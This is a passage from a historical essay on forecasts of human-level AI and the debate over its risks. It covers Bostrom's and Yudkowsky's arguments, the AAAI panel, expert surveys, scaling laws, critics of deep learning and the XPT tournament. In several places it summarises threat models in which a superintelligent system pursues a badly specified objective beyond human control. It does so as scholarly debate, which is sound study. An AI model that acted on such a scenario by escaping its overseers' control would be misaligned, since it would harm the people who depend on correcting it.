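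They were right about the gap in the reasoning, but hardware turned out to matter more than many AI researchers had assumed. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, later cited the success of neural networks as evidence that hardware had been the obstacle. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, from about 2014, he notes that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Many researchers had given up on neural networks in the meantime.

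### From dates to dangers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught essayist, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to help bring about superintelligence. Within a few years he came to believe that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity unless its designers first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up that problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky addressed the weak step in Good's argument, the question of how much more intelligence a mind gains by improving itself. He argued from the evolution of the human brain that the returns need not shrink quickly.

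Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published the most influential version of the case in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the danger he described, people specify an objective badly, a system more intelligent than they are pursues it in ways they did not foresee, and they may be unable to undo the result. The system need not be malicious or conscious for this to happen.

Bostrom's main claim was an outcome expectation, namely that superintelligence may well go badly if it comes. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, quote him writing that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near. He also thought that surveyed experts gave too little probability to late dates. Evidence that AI is far away therefore counts heavily against Vinge's forecast but hardly at all against Bostrom's, though it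 affects how urgently anyone should act on Bostrom's.

### Drawing the boundary of the field

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) uses the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists mark some claims and people as outside their science. He treats the line between science and non-science as a practical problem for scientists. By drawing it, they gain intellectual authority and careers, deny both to people they consider pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference. Boundary-work can serve good science, since cranks do exist, and a claim that scientists have pushed outside the boundary may still be false.

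People who worked on AGI remember not being taken seriously. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s had put a person on the lunatic fringe, and that DeepMind's founders still met a lot of eye-rolling at conferences. Successful founders may play up such stories, but there is also a sign of the stigma from the time itself. When Müller and Bostrom wrote a questionnaire for AI experts in 2012, they avoided the terms "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because these would associate the questionnaire with particular groups, and avoided "human-level intelligence" because it provoked resistance.

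The best-documented case of boundary-work is the panel on long-term AI futures that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened in 2008. The society had held the "Dark Ages" discussion in 1984 under a slightly different name. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned the study and chaired it with Selman. AAAI asked the panel to respond to fears that people would lose control of intelligent machines, and named Good and Vinge as having predicted such upheavals. The 25 members included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became prominent critics of these fears. None of the forecasters discussed here was on the panel.

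*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. It attributes the radical views to "futurists and science-fiction authors", and it attributes public anxiety partly to novels and films. The group that studied the question suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable.

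The interim report gives no probability and does not dispute any step of Good's argument. The closest it comes to giving a reason for doubt is a remark that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, which is relevant to when an intelligence explosion might happen. Some panelists wanted further research to define "intelligence explosion" and establish how likely one was. It is hard to see how the panel could ask for that research and already be ready to reassure the public. The report is a short summary, though, and the panelists may have had better reasons than it records. They also supported more work on verifying how complex systems behave, which is close to what the people they doubted were asking for.

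Selman later wrote more frankly in his slides that the warnings had come from outside AI, and that the panel felt they were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces a much longer series of studies back to this panel. A 2016 report from the series assured readers that, unlike in the movies, no race of superhuman robots was on the way. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the leading AI textbook, responded in IEEE Spectrum with *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He was surprised that AI researchers were claiming such machines were impossible, a position earlier researchers had associated with hostile philosophers.

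Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, dismissed fears of superintelligence. He had previously taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and said he saw no realistic path from their current work to the catastrophe that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking feared. The interviewer introduced Musk and Hawking as people who did not know the technology well. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars when nobody has landed there yet. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng used the comparison again while warning that robots would take people's jobs, so he did not reject every criticism of AI.

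Ng argued that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and that this was too limited to lead to superintelligence. That is a fair argument about timing, but his comparison with overcrowding on Mars also assumes a long warning, which is the point in dispute. People would see overcrowding on Mars coming for decades and could stop sending settlers, whereas there might be far less warning of superintelligence if Good was right about an intelligence explosion.

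### Measuring the forecasters

Armstrong and Sotala tried to find out how good the published forecasts were. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance or the midpoint of a range. If a forecaster had given a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date.

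*How We're Predicting AI* gave reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, and people forecasting AI have neither advantage. The predictions varied widely, and those of different experts were often fifty years apart. In an online discussion of the paper, Armstrong added that he had the impression forecasters hardly ever cited or criticised one another.

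The one pattern was that 34 of the 95 predictions placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. One common explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's career. The dates fit this explanation but don't establish it, since people might also choose twenty years because they have only a vague sense that AI is neither close nor remote. Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering weak evidence of a preference for such dates.

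Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named in 2007 after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau. It is often described as a tendency to predict that AI will arrive within one's own lifetime, in time to save one from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, that people predict AI for the very end of their lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The stricter version also implies that a forecaster ten years older should expect AI about ten years sooner. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the collection with 65 predictions, shows almost no correlation between age and the number of years to AI (r = −0.017).

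These results are strong evidence against the strict version but little evidence either way about the looser one. If a forty-year-old and a fifty-year-old both answer "in twenty years", each may expect to live to see it, but their answers show no correlation with age.

The paper's most damaging finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how people justified their predictions. In that column, "expert authority" meant that a forecaster relied on expert intuition, their own or someone else's, without further reasons. Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article about Minsky,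 was counted as an expert, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a non-expert. Sotala accepted the correction in his own 2016 post of the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Sorting the forecasters by occupation gives different results. The medians below come from AI Impacts and cover predictions made since 2000. The percentages come from a recount by Armstrong that Grace published with her correction.

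| Forecasters | Median date for human-level AI | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The medians come from small groups of 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each of the remaining groups. But after the correction, it is no longer possible to say that expertise made no difference. The forecasts still differ widely and still show some clustering, though the clustering is much stronger among AGI researchers and futurists than among other AI researchers.

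Armstrong and Sotala's claim that recent forecasts resembled past failures has only weak support. Just 15 predictions had failed by 2012, and a prediction made since 1950 could fail by then only if it named a fairly early date. The failures therefore could not include forecasts that AI was a century or more away.

AI Impacts also found that surveys produced dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. Readers who saw only the public forecasts would have overestimated how confident experts were of early AI, which alone justified discounting those forecasts somewhat.

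### The same experts, counted twice

Surveys partly avoid this problem by including people who would not have volunteered a forecast. In 2006, the organisers of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never".

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines able to do most human jobs, and asked for the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They also asked what would happen afterwards.

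| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Mean chance that the effect on humanity is bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
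| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

The combined figures overrepresent the AGI researchers, who made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied. The groups' forecast dates differed by only about ten years. They disagreed more about what would come after. The AGI group gave an existential catastrophe a 24% chance on average, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors.

People who think the question is confused may not answer it. Hubert Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got answers from three. Those answers gave no sign that the others expected later dates, but three are too few to settle the matter. Among the hundred most-cited authors, about 15 are known to have given 2050 or earlier as their even-odds date. The true number could be anywhere from 15 to 86, depending on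 what the 71 who did not answer believed.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Bostrom's use of such surveys and arranged one of his own. In March 2016 AAAI sent a single question to 193 of its Fellows, researchers with long records of achievement. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies:

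| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review*, with the headline claim that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted 92.5% of the Fellows as agreeing with him.

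Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied that Etzioni had never asked the Fellows about a threat. Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. He and Dafoe argued that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They wrote that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

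Both readings depend on the 67.5% of Fellows who chose "more than 25 years", but neither headline follows from that answer, which covers both 2042 and the year 3000. A Fellow who thought superintelligence had a one in ten chance of arriving this century had no way to say so. Dafoe and Russell had better support for their argument that the two surveys agreed. The most-cited authors had given even odds of HLMI, the easier target, by 2050, and even odds of superintelligence within thirty years after that, so most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" as well.

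Only Bostrom's survey had included a question about the threat itself. More than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. This is better evidence that experts were concerned than Etzioni had that they were not, but it comes from 29 people who chose to answer. Dafoe also had a tie to Bostrom's side, as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

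### Arguments and credentials

Etzioni's article had also quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. In a response printed below Dafoe and Russell's reply, Etzioni apologised for the quotation but stood by his view that claims about risk need data. He had made a more substantive objection elsewhere. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the popular dystopian vision confuses intelligence with autonomy. A very capable program need not have aims of its own. Dafoe and Russell answer that the risk arises when people give a system a badly specified objective, so it needs no aims beyond the ones it receives. Whether that answer is enough depends on how independently people let such systems act, a question worth debating and unrelated to anyone's credentials.

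The same Marginal Revolution post begins with the observation that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all expressed alarm, were not AI researchers. That was a reasonable point to make about people who were asking others to trust their judgment. Armstrong and Sotala advise readers to give a non-expert's prediction no benefit of the doubt, and to imagine the same words coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. A reader whose verdict changes with the author is judging the author. By this test, it was fair to discount Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates heavily, because they rested on a judgment that hardware would be enough. Anyone can examine Good's and Bostrom's arguments, so the AAAI panel had little excuse for answering them with a remark about science fiction.

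People who warned about the risks also appealed to experts' credentials. Dafoe and Russell listed Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Good and Minsky among those who had pointed to the risks. They also cited Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But eminent experts can be wrong when they promise a technology, as Simon was, as well as when they dismiss one.

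When Russell later wrote a book on superintelligence, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called it important partly as proof that top scientists now took the subject seriously. In his slides, Selman recommended "Friendly AI by design" and put Russell's name beside it, although "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's phrase. The idea had become easier to accept from a professor with a famous textbook, which suggests some of the earlier resistance was to the people who held it.

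Selman saw sentiment change among a good fraction of AI researchers in the five years after the panel met. He said the main reason was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. He did not include the outsiders' arguments among his reasons.

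## 2012 to 2022: deep learning and the surveys of AI researchers

Machine perception, which Selman credited with changing his colleagues' minds, improved abruptly in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. For 15.3% of the photographs, the right category was not among the network's five guesses, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network had trained for about six days on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. The result supported Selman's view that neural networks had mostly lacked data and computing power.

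Researchers soon used deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, for speech, translation and the game of Go. Then they scaled it up, most of all in language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. GPT-3 could translate or do simple arithmetic from a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks.

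Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of scale in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They tracked the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts the next word. When they increased a model's size and training data along with the computing power C, the loss fell roughly as follows:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Some of the trends in the paper held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

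Kurzweil had assumed that better hardware would bring intelligence, whereas Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect of scale, though on something much narrower than intelligence. Both sides could cite the result. The loss fell smoothly and showed no sign of levelling off, but by the same formula, halving it takes about a million times as much computing power. How far scaling leads depends on how much useful ability comes with a small drop in loss, which the formula does not show.

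### "The Bitter Lesson"

"The Bitter Lesson", a short essay that Rich Sutton published in March 2019, made the best-known general case for computing power. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. He described a pattern he saw in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying, but progress then levels off. Eventually a general method that can use far more computing power, by searching or learning, overtakes their program. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had preferred the approach that lost.

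Sutton's claim was partly about motives. If he was right, experts in a subject will tend to underrate methods that make their expertise less necessary. He offered no separate evidence that this was why researchers resisted such methods, and they also had a good practical reason to build in knowledge, since it worked better on the computers they had.

The essay is a strong argument against hand-built knowledge but a weaker forecast, since it relies on a few chosen cases and gives no date by which computing power should win. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, replied within days in "A Better Lesson" that the successes had needed plenty of human ingenuity too. For example, people designed image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Accepting the lesson also does not require favoring language models. Sutton himself said in a 2025 interview with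 Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted they were the right route, because they imitate what people have written and do not learn from experience.

Other AI researchers gave computing power only part of the credit. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked respondents how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least, but the estimates for the five inputs were fairly similar. Many people answered 0% or 100%, so some had probably misunderstood the question.

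### Objections to the method and to the companies

Some critics of scaling doubted that the method could produce understanding, and others objected to what large companies were doing with it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, made both criticisms.

Most of the paper is about harm. Training large models uses a lot of energy, and the people who suffer most from climate change are often the least likely to benefit from the models. Text from the internet overrepresents some groups and contains their prejudices, and companies collect too much of it for anyone to document properly. Readers may also assume that fluent text was written by someone who means it. A very capable system could have all of these problems, and its capability would make some of them more serious.

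The claim relevant to capability is that a language model has access only to the form of language, not its meaning. Bender and Alexander Koller had argued for this in 2020 with a thought experiment. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to imitate their replies from statistical patterns alone. It passes for one of them until the other, attacked by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a stick, so it cannot give a useful answer. The argument is good if text carries too little information about the world to answer such questions, but that has to be tested empirically.

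Google, where Gebru worked, asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She left in December 2020; she said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Her treatment gave people a reason to distrust what companies publish about their own systems, but it is not evidence about what the systems can do.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had sold an AI company to Uber, criticized deep learning as a method. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he listed ten weaknesses, including that neural networks need enormous amounts of data, transfer poorly to new situations and cannot easily tell causes from correlations. He wanted to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry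 juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

Systematic evidence also supported this kind of doubt. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that BERT, a leading language model from Google, scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, only three points below untrained people. It had learned that words such as "not" tended to appear in the right answers. When Niven and Kao changed the test so that these cues no longer helped, the score fell to the level of guessing. Researchers who had seen several such results had good reason to be skeptical of the next high score.

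In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (2022), Marcus added that the scaling laws measured word prediction, not comprehension. That was correct, but it means only that the laws don't guarantee understanding, and larger models might still achieve it. His examples of mistakes were also inconclusive, because a mistake by one model doesn't show whether a larger one will make it. He also had a stake in the argument, because in 2019 he and Brooks had helped found a robotics company that planned to go beyond deep learning. OpenAI's researchers likewise had a stake in scaling.

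The psychologist Steven Pinker raises the more basic objection that intelligence is not a single quantity which can be increased. He argues that any mechanism is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will continue the trend until they surpass people. He also accuses Pinker of having doubted further progress at each new GPT model since 2019, though this is an opponent's account. Alexander's reply counts against the claim that nothing general is improving, but it doesn't establish how far the improvement will go or whether slow experiments will hold it back.

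### Four surveys, from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has surveyed a much wider range of researchers. It writes to every author it can find from leading AI conferences and asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is how it defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable.

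The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results up to 2023. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The figures for that survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
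|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them. The published date is the year in which the average of all the curves reaches 50%. Other ways of averaging are possible. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a report by Tom Adamczewski, who revised the analysis and released code that lets anyone try alternatives.

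A forecaster who learns nothing new should push the date back as time passes, because each year without HLMI rules out the earliest possibilities. Moving the date earlier means progress has been a surprise. Between 2016 and 2022 the date hardly moved, despite the release of GPT-3. It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to the others.

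Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers therefore revised their forecasts for the distant goal far more than those for the next ten years. They may have learned something in 2023 about how general the methods were, or they may never have thought much about the distant date, so their estimates of it changed easily.

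The surveys also covered Good's intelligence explosion. In 2023, 299 respondents read an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in 2016. In 2009, the AAAI panel had expressed overall scepticism about such an explosion. Opinion may have shifted between 2009 and 2016, or the panel, writing to reassure the public, may have sounded more certain than its members' colleagues were in private.

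The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. By the end of 2024 the median had risen to 10%, according to Portfolio. Of the same researchers, 34% preferred faster global AI progress over the next five years and 34% preferred slower.

### 2047 or 2116

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,714 survey respondents the HLMI question and 774 others, chosen at random, the question about occupations. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. The second gave full automation of occupations a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The second group should therefore have given full automation about a 50% chance by 2047.

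Each person answered only one of the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the groups were alike, so most of the difference must come from the questions. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues do not know what produced it and list several possibilities. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before thinking of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Some may have pictured physical work, or the time it takes for employers to adopt machines, although the question asked only about feasibility.

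The researchers most often named "computer and mathematical" occupations, which include their own, as the last to be automated (91 answers). Perhaps people see the difficulties of their own work most clearly, or perhaps they don't like to think of it as replaceable.

A second framing effect came from whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and their answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away. It asked the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year, and their answers put a 50% chance 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and there is no evidence about which wording produces more accurate forecasts.

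A single date from these surveys is therefore a poor basis for a plan. Someone who quotes 2047 as the experts' forecast has picked one wording of the question, and a sceptic could just as fairly quote 2116 from the same survey. Comparisons over time are safer because the wording stayed almost identical, and both measures moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. Conclusions that hold under every wording are also safe to rely on. Even under the wording that produced later dates, researchers gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037, which doesn't fit the claim that they consider human-level AI a fantasy. Neither set of answers supports the claim that they mostly expected it within a few years.

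### Who replied

Most of the people AI Impacts wrote to did not answer. In a comment on Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. Sarma and colleagues mention a related worry, that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers optimistic about what their field can achieve.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%, as everyone else. A response rate of about 10% is also normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each, which should have attracted some with no particular interest in the subject.

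This is a convincing reply to the suggestion that worried researchers produced the extinction figure, but it is less complete for the dates. The best evidence on the dates is that people who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and expected HLMI about 11 years earlier, so a fuller sample might well have given an earlier date. The surveys' coverage of company researchers also worsened over the years. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. These researchers know the newest systems best, and they also have the most to gain if people believe in those systems.

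### The "fire alarm" argument

Surveys measure what researchers say when asked anonymously, but Eliezer Yudkowsky was more interested in why so few of them raised the subject unasked. His October 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent.

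| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If three students had each behaved as they would have alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Latané and Darley thought that each student tried to look calm while glancing at the others, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what the others believe.

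Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave without looking foolish, even though smoke under a door is better evidence of fire. He argued that AGI would have no such alarm, and that researchers would keep calling it decades away until it was very close, because they were judging by how hard their current work felt and by what sounded respectable.

He had tested this on a conference panel that had placed AGI far in the future, asking the panelists to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly would not do within two years. After a silence, one panelist named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles like the one about the councilmen and the demonstrators. The panelist was narrowly right. GPT-2 scored about 71% in February 2019, and another model passed 90% later that year.

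The experiment can explain why people stay quiet, which makes the colleagues' silence weak evidence about what they think, but it gives no reason to believe that AGI is near. Latané and Darley knew that the smoke was there, whereas the dispute about AGI is over whether there are any signs of it. Yudkowsky also cited Wilbur Wright, who in 1901 thought powered flight was fifty years off and flew two years later, but Simon had made the opposite mistake of expecting AI too soon.

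Events have since partly tested Yudkowsky's prediction. Researchers' forecast dates moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, but by 13 years after ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT acted somewhat like an alarm. Researchers revised their forecasts for specific tasks only slightly, which would make sense if ChatGPT had also changed which beliefs were respectable. But the survey was anonymous, which should have weakened any pressure to give respectable answers from the start.

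### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

The NLP Community Metasurvey tested for pluralistic ignorance more directly. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of the community they thought would agree. The 480 participants included 327 from the main target group, researchers with at least two recent papers in the field's leading venues. Those 327 made up about 5% of that group.

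| Statement, in short | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
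| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |

Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree with the statement on scaling, nearly three times the true figure. They also overestimated how many believed in the usefulness of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and underestimated how many thought progress would need linguistic structure or other built-in knowledge. The field showed pluralistic ignorance, but on scaling it was the opposite of what Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. A large majority doubted the statement and thought that nearly half of their colleagues agreed with it.

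A likely reason is that enthusiasts for scaling were more visible, since they worked at companies that announced a larger model every few months. The result doesn't refute Yudkowsky's account of 2017, because models were much weaker then and respondents were guessing their colleagues' opinions on methods rather than their fears. The large errors that Michael and colleagues singled out in their summary did not concern AGI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 44% of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about the date of HLMI, and 10% thought they disagreed "a lot". The forecasts varied widely, so some people probably underestimated how unusual their own were.

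The metasurvey also found that at least 40% of respondents thought recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI but did not accept that scaling alone would solve the problems of their own field. Public debate tends to merge belief in the importance of large models with belief that scaling is enough. Researchers who doubt that scaling is enough may still expect AGI soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll of 103 AI researchers that the website Cybernews ran in October 2026. In that poll, 52% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must have held both views, and so expected the breakthrough soon or thought it had already come.

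## From 2022: attempts to find out why informed people disagree

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which let millions of people who had never read a forecast about AI judge a language model for themselves. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Kestin and Soares note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

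Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards global governance of AI, on the grounds that scientists and experts had declared it a threat on a par with nuclear war. Fisher and Severini object that he presented a deeply divided field as if it had a single view. The statement's wording made this easy because it contains no probability or date. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it.

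### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The largest attempt to bring the two sides together was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then debated in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again and revised their forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

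Forecasting tournaments normally pay for accuracy, but they cannot pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such questions comes too slowly for an ordinary tournament to work. XPT therefore paid mostly for other things, including, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, arguments that persuaded other participants. For long-run questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. This gives people a reason to think carefully if they expect others to do so, but it also rewards knowing the conventional answer, even if it is wrong.

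The median forecasts for AI were:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
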